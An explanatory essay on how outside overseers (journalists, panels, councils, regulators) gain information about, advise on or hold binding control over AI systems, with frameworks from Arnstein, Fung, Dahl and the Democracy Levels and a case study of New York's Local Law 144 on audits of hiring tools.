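# Transparency, consultation and binding control in the oversight of AI systems

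## Being told, being asked and being able to decide

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people who do not run the system check what it does. These overseers can include journalists, auditors, regulators, works councils and panels of residents. Some receive facts about the system. Others give an opinion, which the organisation in charge may follow or ignore. A few have the authority to stop or change the system even if that organisation disagrees. Words such as "transparency" and "participation" tend to obscure these differences, so an organisation can present a published document or a well-attended meeting as evidence that outsiders have a say.

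Overseers deal with a developer, the organisation that builds an AI system, and a deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. One organisation can be both. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the system affects. Many stakeholders never use the system themselves. For example, when a model scores a welfare application, the caseworker is the user, but the result affects the applicant.

### The decisions that fix what a system does

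A lever is a decision that changes what an AI system does. Suppose that a city's welfare department wants to find fraudulent applications. It trains a model on its past investigations, the model gives each new application a score from 0 to 100, and every application that scores above 70 goes to an investigator. The city is invented, though Amsterdam tested a real model on its own welfare applications. The levers in such a project look like this:

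| Lever | What it fixes | In the welfare model | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether to build a system, and for what task | Hunting for fraud, or finding people whom the city underpays | The deployer's management, or a legislature |
| Training data | The examples from which the system learns | Past investigations, including any habit of visiting one district more than others | The developer |
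| Written behaviour rules | What the system must do and must not do | The model may not use nationality and may not stop a payment by itself | The developer; a deployer can often add its own |
| Decision threshold | The score at which an output has consequences | 70 out of 100 | The deployer |
| Release | When the system starts to affect people, and which people | A start in one district, or in the whole city | The developer for the model, the deployer for its use |
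| Withdrawal | When the system stops | The department switches the model off | The deployer for its own use; the developer, if it still controls the copies |

A large language model's written rules can be a long document, often called a model spec, that the developer uses in training. For such models, "threshold" can also mean a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, list these thresholds among the decisions that might belong to the public. A developer cannot fully withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

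Decisions about an AI system come up more than once. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal that the Alan Turing Institute prepared for the Council of Europe, follows an AI project from planning and problem formulation through data and training to use, monitoring, and finally updating or removal. If the welfare department retrains its model after a year, it has in effect made a new decision about training data, and approval of the original model does not cover that decision.

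Outsiders who join an AI project often arrive after others have made the important decisions. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed 56 publications on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners who had written some of them. The interviewees reported that mandates, timelines and budgets from above largely determined what was open to discussion. Several in the public sector described legislation that required an AI risk assessment tool, so stakeholders could discuss how the agency would deploy it but not whether it should. Project owners also decided, often if not always, who counted as a stakeholder and what role each one played. This control over the agenda and the participants is a form of power, even when a project's staff sincerely want to share power.

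### Three positions for an overseer

**Information access** is a right or permission to see facts about a system, through publication or direct inspection. In the invented city, a journalist requests the model's documents and obtains its list of input variables and its error rates by district. The journalist finds that the model wrongly flags applicants from one district far more often than applicants from other districts, and publishes the finding. The legal right may be strong, since a court might order the department to hand over the documents, but that order would not change the threshold. It stays at 70 until someone inside the department moves it, and whether embarrassment leads them to do so depends on politics.

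**Consultation** is a process in which overseers give views that the decision-maker may accept or ignore. For example, a panel of residents asks the department to drop postcodes from the model and raise the threshold to 85. The department may well do both, and the panel will then have influenced the system, but the process is still consultation because the department was free to refuse. A law may oblige the department to convene the panel or answer it in writing, but this is also consultation if the department must only listen to the panel and can still reject its requests.

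**Binding control** is authority to make, block or reverse a decision about a system without the decision-maker's consent. If the elected city council vetoes the launch, the department may not use the model, even if its managers are convinced it should. Making, blocking and reversing are separate powers, and this council has only the power to block. It cannot order better training data, and it cannot withdraw its approval after the launch unless the city's rules allow it. The veto also doesn't apply if, six months later, the department lowers the threshold to 60 and sends investigators to many more households. Anyone who claims that a body has binding control over an AI system therefore needs to specify which decisions it can make, block or reverse.

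None of the three terms implies praise or blame, unlike the terms in the best-known scale of public participation, which dates from a dispute over American cities in the 1960s.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein was chief advisor on citizen participation in the Model Cities Program, a federal scheme for renewing poor urban neighbourhoods, in 1967 and 1968. Officials in the program spoke constantly of involving residents. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) argued that citizen participation ought to mean redistributing power, and that without this, officials could claim to have considered all sides while only some sides benefited. She sorted the practices she had seen into eight rungs by how much power residents had over the final plan. The bottom two were non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power.

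| Rung | What residents get | An illustration from the article |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on a committee that exists to win their support | Residents sign for a $2 million-a-year service centre, unaware that it will only refer them to the same old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their supposed failings | A father complains that a hospital sent his dying baby home, and a local agency invites him to child-care sessions |
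| 3. Informing | Facts, usually in one direction and late | In Providence, an official's technical talk persuades residents to accept four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one |
| 4. Consultation | A hearing, a survey or a meeting | Officials in New Haven ask a hostile crowd to raise hands for or against a health clinic |
| 5. Placation | Some seats or an advisory role, while others keep the right to decide | A few hand-picked poor residents join a board on which the established members hold the majority |
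| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone | Philadelphia gives a residents' organisation five of eleven seats and a say over every plan |
| 7. Delegated power | The dominant voice over a particular program | A New Haven neighbourhood corporation holds eleven of twenty-one seats and most of the planning money |
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of a program or institution | A neighbourhood corporation receives its funds with no intermediary |

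Information access corresponds to rung three, and consultation to rungs four and five. Binding control begins at partnership, and the Philadelphia case shows that it depends heavily on the exact rules. Residents held five of the eleven seats, so the other members could outvote them. Their power came from a separate provision that barred the agency from sending a plan to the city council until it had settled any differences with them. This let residents block a plan but not adopt one, because federal law gave the city council the final veto. Arnstein concluded that this veto kept any Model City from reaching the eighth rung. By her count, only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so after angry demands from residents.

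Arnstein was less dismissive of the middle rungs than the word "tokenism" suggests. She wrote that informing people can be the most important first step toward legitimate participation and that consulting them can also be a legitimate step, but that both become a sham when officials stop there. Consultation worked in one of her own cases, in Denver, where planners had assumed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to replace the education program with new credit institutions. Arnstein also conceded that neither residents nor officials form a single bloc, and that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs.

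Writers on AI have adopted the ladder with little change. *The Right to AI* (2025) rates ordinary practice as informing or consultation at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the ladder's tokenistic middle when they carry no enforceable right of influence. *Going public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI labs, sets the ladder beside a later spectrum of participation, whose stronger forms include citizen-led boards that make decisions about datasets.

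### Fung's three questions, and the case against the ladder

The ladder measures only one dimension, whereas Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, asks three questions about any public forum and treats the answers as independent.

Forums differ first in who takes part. Most are open to anyone who turns up, which favours people who are wealthier, better educated or more opinionated. Organisers can correct for this by recruiting from groups that rarely attend, or by choosing participants at random. They can also rely on unpaid volunteers with a deep interest in the matter, or on paid representatives of organised interests.

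He then asks how participants communicate and decide. In the least demanding mode, they listen as spectators. They may go further and express preferences, or develop new ones after study and discussion. Some forums also reach a collective choice, either by bargaining and counting votes or by deliberating towards agreement. The most demanding mode is technical expertise, which usually excludes citizens.

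His last question concerns authority, where Fung distinguishes five grades:

- Participants educate themselves and expect no influence.
- They influence officials indirectly, by moving public opinion.
- They advise officials, who commit themselves to receiving the advice and keep the decision.
- They govern jointly with officials, as parents and staff do on Chicago's local school councils.
- They decide directly, as a New England town meeting does.

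In the invented city, the residents' panel advises and the council decides. The journalist has indirect influence, a grade that the ladder doesn't include. Fung's example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Congress created to make recommendations and which arguably drew most of its influence from public interest in its report. Access to information can therefore change a decision even when the people who have it take no part in making that decision, provided that enough people care about what is revealed. The other two questions matter as much for the panel. Twelve residents drawn by lot who study error rates for a month may give very different advice from twelve who happened to see a poster, even though both groups have the same authority.

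The main criticism of the ladder follows from this separation. Fung objects that it describes how much influence people have while also implying that they should have more. Citizen control is the top rung, so every lower rung looks like a shortfall, although an advisory role suits the public better in some settings. He argues that the authority participants need depends on the problem participation is meant to fix. If officials have merely lost touch with public opinion, a representative and well-informed forum can help them without any formal power. But officials typically ignore advice when a corrupt or exclusive system benefits the advantaged, so participants then need direct authority. By this reasoning, the residents' panel might be enough if the welfare department had misjudged what people find intrusive, but would probably fail if the department gained from ignoring the problem.

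Tritter and McCallum (2006), in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, also criticize the ladder, drawing on health care. They argue that its exclusive focus on power leaves out the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring, and the fact that some people see taking part as a goal in itself.

*The Arnstein Gap* (Bailey and Grossardt, 2025) offers some evidence on what people want from participation. It reports two decades of anonymous polls in which people at planning meetings and professional forums were shown the ladder and asked which rung described current practice and which would be ideal. Of more than 8,000 responses from 24 countries, over 96 percent named partnership as the ideal, and almost none named citizen control. Participants at most forums placed current practice at around rung three. They were not a random sample, and "partnership" is a more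 attractive word than "placation" or "control", so the labels probably explain some of the agreement. Still, the result counts against the idea that people want as much control as they can get. It also gives organisations no grounds for stopping at consultation, since partnership means that officials cannot decide alone.

Defenders of the ladder reply that critics consider only half of Arnstein's position. Gaber (2019), in *Building "A Ladder of Citizen Participation"*, examined archives and Arnstein's life history and found that her article covers only half of her work on participation at the federal housing department. In the other half, she looked to local governments to lead in building long-term partnerships with community groups. The article also lists arguments against community control that it says readers should take seriously, including cost, inefficiency and the fragmentation of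 public services. Varwell (2022), in *A Literature Review of Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation*, reviewed 69 works across five sectors and concluded that the ladder remains valuable because power is central to it.

This reply defends Arnstein better than it defends her diagram. Readers usually see the diagram without the rest of her work, and its layout still suggests that the top rung is best. It makes sense to keep using the ladder to ask who can decide, but without assuming that a higher rung is better.

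### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues have built a scale for AI that addresses the same question as the ladder in more exact terms. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 and modelled it partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving has passed from a person to a machine. Their levels describe how much decision-making power has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as an AI company that can act without meaningful checks, to a democratic process. They define a democratic process as a way of making collective decisions in which participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage. Elections qualify, as do citizens' assemblies with members chosen by lot.

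The scale has six levels, from L0 to L5, and the democratic side gains one more role at each level above L0. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

| Level | What the democratic side does | Rules on AI persuasion | In terms of the three positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing formal | The company writes the rules | Neither consultation nor binding control |
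| L1 | Informs the decision, when the company asks and on a question the company sets | The process produces recommendations, and the company turns them into rules as it sees fit | Consultation |
| L2 | Specifies a finished decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance | The process produces finished rules, which apply as written unless the company steps in | Usually consultation, with the burden of acting on the company |
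| L3 | Makes a binding decision within its remit | The rules apply as written unless an agreed procedure finds them infeasible | Binding control |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions in a process that starts automatically under set conditions | A plan to deploy a model sets off the process | Binding control that does not wait for an invitation |
| L5 | Also governs when and how such processes run, through checks and balances | Democratic processes decide what sets off a revision of the rules | Binding control over the procedure as well |

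L2 is hard to place because the rules take effect if the company does nothing, but the company can still refuse them. The importance of that power depends on the criteria for a veto. If the company may veto only rules that break the law, the democratic process decides nearly everything, and L2 comes close to binding control. L2 differs little from L1 if the company may veto any rule it considers unwise, except that a refusal becomes a visible act. The infeasibility exception at L3 needs the same scrutiny, since its effect depends largely on who judges what is feasible.

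One organisation can be at several levels at once. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a company whose decisions on releasing models are at L2 while its model spec is at L4. Their real example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation of posts. They place its rulings on individual posts at L4 because these are binding and regular, but its opinions on general policy at L1 because these are only advisory. They class Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the American public proposed and rated principles for a model, as a move from L0 towards L1, because the company kept the final say over which principles to use.

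The residents' panel in the invented city is at L1. The council's veto is harder to place on the scale. It binds the department, as at L3, and if every launch must go to the council, the council's involvement is automatic, as at L4. But the levels describe processes that produce decisions, and the council writes no rules for the model. An appointed regulator that could order the model's withdrawal would also have binding control, but this would not place the department at any level, because the scale counts only power that passes to democratic processes.

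The journalist does not appear on the scale. A company that publishes its training data, test results and behaviour rules is at L0 if it decides alone, and so is one that publishes nothing. The framework deals with information in a separate set of conditions for a good process. One of them, "legibility", is whether outsiders can understand and verify how the process ran and why it reached its decision. Another is whether the process takes critical information into account. Neither gives anyone outside the process a right to see facts about the AI system, so access to information has to be assessed separately from the levels. A council could have an unquestioned veto over the welfare model and still approve it without seeing the error rates that the journalist obtained.

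## How to tell whether an overseer has power

Suppose the welfare department in the invented city raises its threshold from 70 to 85, as the residents' panel asked. The panel may still have had no influence on the change. Perhaps months earlier the department had already settled on 85 because its investigators could not keep up with their cases. Whether the panel mattered depends on the default decision, which is what the department would have done without the panel.

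An overseer has power over a decision to the extent that the outcome follows the overseer's wishes when the decision-maker wants something else. Cases where both want the same thing are not evidence of power, no matter how many there are. Power comes in degrees and, like binding control, applies to particular decisions.

### Agreement, luck and power

The definition adapts an older one from political science. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but they would have done so anyway, and nobody would call this power. A police officer who makes traffic turn at a junction where most cars go straight on does have power. Dahl measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

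M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that someone does a thing if the other party acts, and p₂ is the probability if the other party does not. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor leaves the chance at 1 percent, so M is 0. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99 percent, so M is 0.98.

The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished power from luck in an essay on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes the essay's main definitions. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. If the department would do what the panel wants 60 percent of the time without being asked, and 70 percent of the time when asked, the panel's luck is 0.6 and its decisiveness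 is 0.1.

Barry distinguished power from decisiveness, which depends on what everyone else happens to want at the time. The more opposition an actor can overcome, the more power it has. A panel that can sway an indifferent department but never a hostile one has little power, even if it is decisive this year.

A body can get outcomes close to its wishes through power or luck, and the European Parliament has done both. Under the co-decision procedure, a European law needed the Parliament's agreement. Under the consultation procedure, the Parliament gave an opinion that the member states' governments could reject. *Between Power and Luck* (Selck and Steunenberg, 2004) used models of lawmaking to explain why outcomes were close to the Parliament's wishes. It found that the Parliament was rather influential under co-decision but mostly lucky under consultation, where other actors already held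 similar positions.

### Uptake and conflict uptake

Organisations that consult outsiders often report an uptake rate, the share of recommendations they adopted. The conflict uptake rate is the same share, calculated only for recommendations that went against the default decision. Suppose the residents' panel makes 20 recommendations, 12 of which the department had already planned to carry out, and the department adopts 14 in all.

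| Recommendations | Made | Adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with the department's plans | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Against the department's plans | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| All | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The uptake rate is 70 percent, but the conflict uptake rate is only 25 percent. If the department carries out everything it had planned, the two are linked by a simple formula:

conflict uptake = (uptake − share already planned) ÷ (1 − share already planned)

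With these numbers, the conflict uptake rate is (0.70 − 0.60) ÷ 0.40 = 0.25. If the department had already planned 14 of the 20, the uptake rate would still be 70 percent, but the conflict uptake rate would be zero. Another panel might make ten recommendations, all against the department's plans, and see four adopted. Its uptake rate of 40 percent would look worse in an annual report, although the panel would have changed more decisions than the first one did.

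Published figures rarely allow this calculation. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations to Meta since 2021, of which 74 percent are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The last category is work that by Meta's account needed no recommendation, and the 74 percent does not separate it from the rest. The board also lists changes that it says Meta made in response, such as labels on AI-created content, so it may well have had influence, but the 74 percent does not measure that influence.

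Data from Spanish local government come closer. Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, traced 571 proposals from 39 participatory processes, including citizens' councils and exercises in which residents help to allocate a budget. The local authorities fully implemented about 35 percent of the proposals, and the rest split almost evenly between partial implementation and rejection. The researchers then estimated how the chance of full implementation varied with the kind of proposal:

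| Kind of proposal | Chance of full implementation |
|---|---|
| Fits existing policy and practice | 42% |
| Challenges existing policy or practice | 26% |
| Full support from the governing party and the responsible officials | 46% |
| Ambiguous support or none | 17% |

The figures for support come closer to measuring conflict uptake than the figures for policy, because officials sometimes want to break with their own past practice. The 17 percent figure covers proposals with lukewarm support as well as those officials opposed, so the rate for opposed proposals alone may be lower. Font and colleagues conclude that authorities listen selectively, and that many successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without any public demand.

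Conflict uptake is unstable when there are few conflicts. One more success would raise the panel's rate from 25 to 37.5 percent. A panel that stops asking for things it expects the department to refuse will have a higher rate but less effect. The rate also gives a change of font the same weight as a change of threshold. Similarly, Dür (2008) argues in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that a lobbying group that succeeds on only 20 percent of issues can be quite influential if those are the issues it cares about most.

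### Estimating the default decision

Nobody can observe what the department would have done without the panel, so a researcher has to infer it. Three kinds of evidence help, but each can be misleading.

A draft published before the panel meets gives a baseline to compare with the final decision. But the department may have softened the draft because it knew what the panel would want, in which case the comparison understates the panel's influence. Officials can also put an unpopular rule in the draft so that they can later be seen to drop it, which makes the comparison overstate the panel's influence.

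Dated plans, such as budgets, contracts and internal schedules, can show that a change was under way before anyone recommended it. They are less informative about changes that appear in no plan. Suppose similar departments make one in ten such changes without a recommendation. The panel's conflict uptake rate of 25 percent then overstates its effect, which in Dahl's terms is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

A researcher can estimate that background rate using a comparison group. If several cities use the same model and only some have panels, the researcher can compare how often each group raises its threshold. Cities that set up panels probably have more sympathetic officials, though, so they might have raised the threshold without one. Assigning panels to cities at random would solve this, but governments seldom allow it. Comparison is harder still for a large AI developer, because few companies are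 similar to it.

An overseer can also succeed by keeping a decision unchanged. Suppose a contractor presses the department to lower the threshold to 50, the panel objects, and it stays at 70. If the department would otherwise have lowered it, the default decision was 50 and the panel prevented it. A researcher who took the existing threshold as the default would miss the panel's effect. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of lobbying success differ depending on whether they account for the outcome that would apply without a new decision.

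Dür compares three ways to study influence. Researchers can trace a decision step by step, but a missing document or a private conversation may hide real influence. They can ask the people involved, but lobbyists and officials have reasons to exaggerate or play down their part. In European trade policy, business lobbyists and campaign groups each complained that the other side had the influence. Researchers can also compare outcomes with what each group wanted, but this tends to count luck as influence. Dür recommends combining methods that err in opposite directions.

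Even basic records can be poor. *Tracing the Impact of Proposals from Participatory Processes* (Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith, 2016) describes 162 interviews held to establish what had happened to the proposals in the Spanish data. Some processes had left no list of proposals, while others had left several. Authorities had implemented 29 proposals and later abandoned them. Judgements about which proposals challenged existing policy came largely from interviewees, many of them local officials, and the worst-run processes may be missing from the sample. A better record, such as the ledger linking contributions to system changes proposed in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), would help, but it would still not show what the decision-maker would have done without those contributions.

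### Seats on a board

A seat gives an overseer a vote, but whether that vote matters depends on the voting rule and the other members. Suppose a company creates a board of 12 to approve new AI systems and gives stakeholders four of the seats. Decisions need a simple majority, or seven votes. If the other eight members always vote together, the stakeholders' votes never change the outcome. If the eight split five to three, the stakeholders can join the three and win.

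Now suppose a decision also needs the consent of the stakeholder group. The same four people can then stop any proposal, however the others vote. They still cannot adopt one alone, since they have only four of the seven votes required. The residents in Philadelphia had this kind of power.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, puts a number on voting power. It goes through every possible combination of votes and counts the cases in which one voter could turn a winning side into a losing one by switching. A voter's index is its share of all these cases. If the four stakeholders always vote as one, the results are:

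| Rule | Stakeholders' share if the other eight vote as one | Stakeholders' share if the other eight vote separately |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0% | 48% |
| Majority plus the stakeholders' consent | 50% | 57% |

A third of the seats can therefore carry anything from none of the voting power to more than half of it. When the other members are divided, voting as a bloc gives the four stakeholders 48 percent of the voting power, compared with 33 percent if all 12 members voted separately. Gelman (2003) analyses this incentive to form blocs in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The same arithmetic applies to workers who hold a minority of seats on a company's board.

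The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but few real boards vote that way. Some theorists think a measure of power has to leave out voters' preferences, though *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* disputes this. The index is useful for checking an overseer's voting rules, but the members' actual alliances matter just as much. The index also leaves out who writes the proposals, which matters because a board cannot vote on a system that management never brings to it.

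### Hard cases

An overseer can have power without using its veto. Suppose that the department expects the council to veto a model that uses nationality, so it removes nationality before the council sees the model. The council then approves the model without objection. It has overruled nothing, and its conflict uptake rate cannot be calculated because no conflicts were recorded. It still had power, because the department would have kept nationality in the model if the council had no veto. In such cases, the default decision has to be what the department would have done if the overseer had no authority, not merely if the overseer had said nothing. Dür gives a real example from agricultural policy, where the European Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react before it proposes any reform, so the lobbies may need to do little visible lobbying.

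However, an overseer that does nothing may be merely lucky rather than powerful. The political scientist Keith Dowding uses the term "systematic luck" for groups that get what they want without acting, because of how society is structured. He includes business owners among them, and suggests that, unlike a powerful group, a merely lucky one cannot respond when someone challenges its interests. Lukes and Haglund object that businesses constrain politicians just by operating normally, because governments' chances of re-election depend on business activity. They argue that when outcomes consistently match a group's interests, this is unlikely to be chance.

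*Structural lobbying power* (2026) draws on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders of larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little, which the researchers interpret as a form of structural power. But these were the leaders' own perceptions, and the pattern could also arise if governments happened to share the organisations' aims. We therefore need further evidence before crediting a quiet overseer with power, such as a memo that mentions the likely veto or a change in the department's behaviour after the veto is abolished.

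**A veto without information.** Suppose the model wrongly flags 4 percent of honest applicants across the city and 15 percent in one district, but the department shows the council only the first figure. The council approves the launch, though it would have refused if it had seen the second. It has power over whether the launch goes ahead, but the outcome doesn't follow its wishes about fair treatment. A council can use its veto to get information by refusing to vote until it sees the district figures, but it is unlikely to try if it doesn't know they exist.

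**Authority without staff.** A regulator might have the authority to withdraw any of 600 AI systems but only three inspectors, each of whom can examine ten systems a year. It would then reach 5 percent of the systems annually. If a violation saves a deployer €200,000 a year and brings a fine of €1 million when an inspector finds it, the expected annual fine is €50,000, and a deployer that considers only money will break the rule. More inspectors or larger fines would change this calculation without any new legal authority. Dahl distinguishes the base of power, which is the resources someone could use, from the means of using them. The regulator's legal authority is part of its base, but it has too few inspectors to use that authority often.

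An adviser whose advice is always followed may or may not have power. In another of Dahl's examples, a company's president announces every new policy and the senior staff comply, but each policy first came from the head of sales. The head of sales appears to run the company despite holding a lower position. Dahl also describes an imaginary senator who guesses how the majority will vote and then votes the same way. This senator is always on the winning side but influences nobody, and the same is true of an adviser who tells a chief executive what the executive already wants to hear.

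The order of events helps to tell these advisers apart, especially if the executive wrote down a different plan before receiving the advice. An adviser who regularly changes such plans has real influence, and the conflict uptake rate will show it. But that rate counts both decisions in which the adviser persuaded the executive and decisions in which the executive had to give way. An adviser with no formal authority can only persuade. Binding control also works on an executive who has heard the arguments and still disagrees, and it continues when a less receptive executive takes over.

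### A checklist

Six questions cover most of what separates real power from the appearance of it:

- Scope: which levers can the overseer move, and can it make, block or reverse a decision, or only comment?
- Timing: does it act while the decision is still open, and again when the system changes?
- Information: can it see the facts that would change its mind, including facts that it did not know to request?
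- Resources: does it have the staff, money, expertise and time to use its authority regularly?
- Enforceability: what happens if the decision-maker refuses to comply, and who can compel it?
- Revocability: who can abolish the overseer, cut its budget, replace its members or narrow its remit, and can the organisation it oversees do so alone?

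## How disclosure is supposed to change behaviour, tested on New York's hiring law

Many laws on AI require an organisation to publish facts and rely on readers to act on them, much as the journalist in the invented city could change the welfare model only through other people's reactions to its error rates. One of the most closely studied is New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers to publish the results of bias tests on certain automated tools that screen job applicants.

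### From a published fact to a changed decision

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared eighteen disclosure policies, among them nutrition labels and public reports of toxic emissions. The policies that worked had a cycle in common. An organisation published facts, people used them in a choice they were making anyway, and the organisation noticed the new choices and changed its conduct. Restaurant hygiene grades, which some American health departments make restaurants display, illustrate the steps:

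| Step | With a restaurant grade | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation publishes the facts | The restaurant hangs its grade in the window | It withholds them, or decides that the rule does not apply |
| People find them | Diners walk past the window | The facts sit on an obscure web page |
| People understand them | An A is better than a C | Only a statistician can read the report |
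| People can act on them | Diners eat next door | There is no alternative, or it costs too much |
| The organisation feels the effect | The restaurant loses money | Too few people act |
| It improves its conduct | The owner cleans the kitchen | Improving the figures is cheaper |

If each of these six steps worked four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Strengthening one step also achieves nothing if another fails completely, so a clearer report doesn't help readers who have no choice to make.

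Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, doubts that publication leads to consequences by itself. An institution can publish a lot without showing how it really behaves, which Fox calls opaque transparency. Even clear information may bring only soft accountability, in which the institution has to answer for its conduct. Hard accountability adds sanctions, and imposing them takes authority as well as information. Fox also points out that publicity works largely through shame, so it has little effect on officials who feel none.

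In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) apply similar doubts to algorithms. People can look at a system's code or figures without understanding how it behaves, and the system may have changed since they were published. Transparency also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. Ananny and Crawford argue that if no institution is ready to use what those individuals find, exposure can produce cynicism instead of change.

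The standard example of successful disclosure is the hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced for restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores then rose and customers began to spend more at cleaner restaurants. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

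Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) challenged the health result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness there was likely to fall afterwards with or without the grades. They ran the same test on other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same "effect", so the original comparison had misjudged what would have happened without the grades. Their challenge does not affect the finding about customers' spending. Higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, since inspectors know what an A is worth to a restaurant. So even here, where customers see a single letter at the door as they choose, researchers can show that customers reacted more easily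 than they can show that anyone's health improved.

### What the law asks of employers

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law binds employers, as deployers, but not the vendors from which most of them lease their tools, although the vendors often hold the data that auditors need. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

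The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to work out the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group and compare it with the rate of the group that does best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of an impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. This is exactly the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule does not settle whether an employer has discriminated.

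*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that Local Law 144 does not require employers to do anything when an audit finds a disparity. An employer can keep using a tool that gives women an impact ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes that figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but different agencies enforce them. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) therefore has binding control over whether the audit and notices exist, but this law gives it no such control over a tool that does badly in its audit.

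### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for audits and notices, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work, such as warehouse jobs.

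The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DCWP's rules define this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. The figures therefore can't establish that about 95 percent of these employers broke the law.

Suppose two employers lease the same résumé scorer. The first gives the score 40 percent of the weight, the interview 30 percent and references 30 percent. Because the score outweighs each of the other factors, this employer needs an audit. The second gives the score 40 percent, the interview 40 percent and references 20 percent. If the score never overrules the rest, this employer needs no audit, though the software and its weight are identical. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to contest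 an employer's reading of them. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on how the rules were drafted, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of which uses need an audit.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. The employer might not use such a tool, might have sent its notices by email, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the sample posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool did not require one.

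Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. One violation continuing for a year costs at most $547,500 (365 days at $1,500 a day). A federal discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 is evidence for such a case. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several reported clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also identified an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

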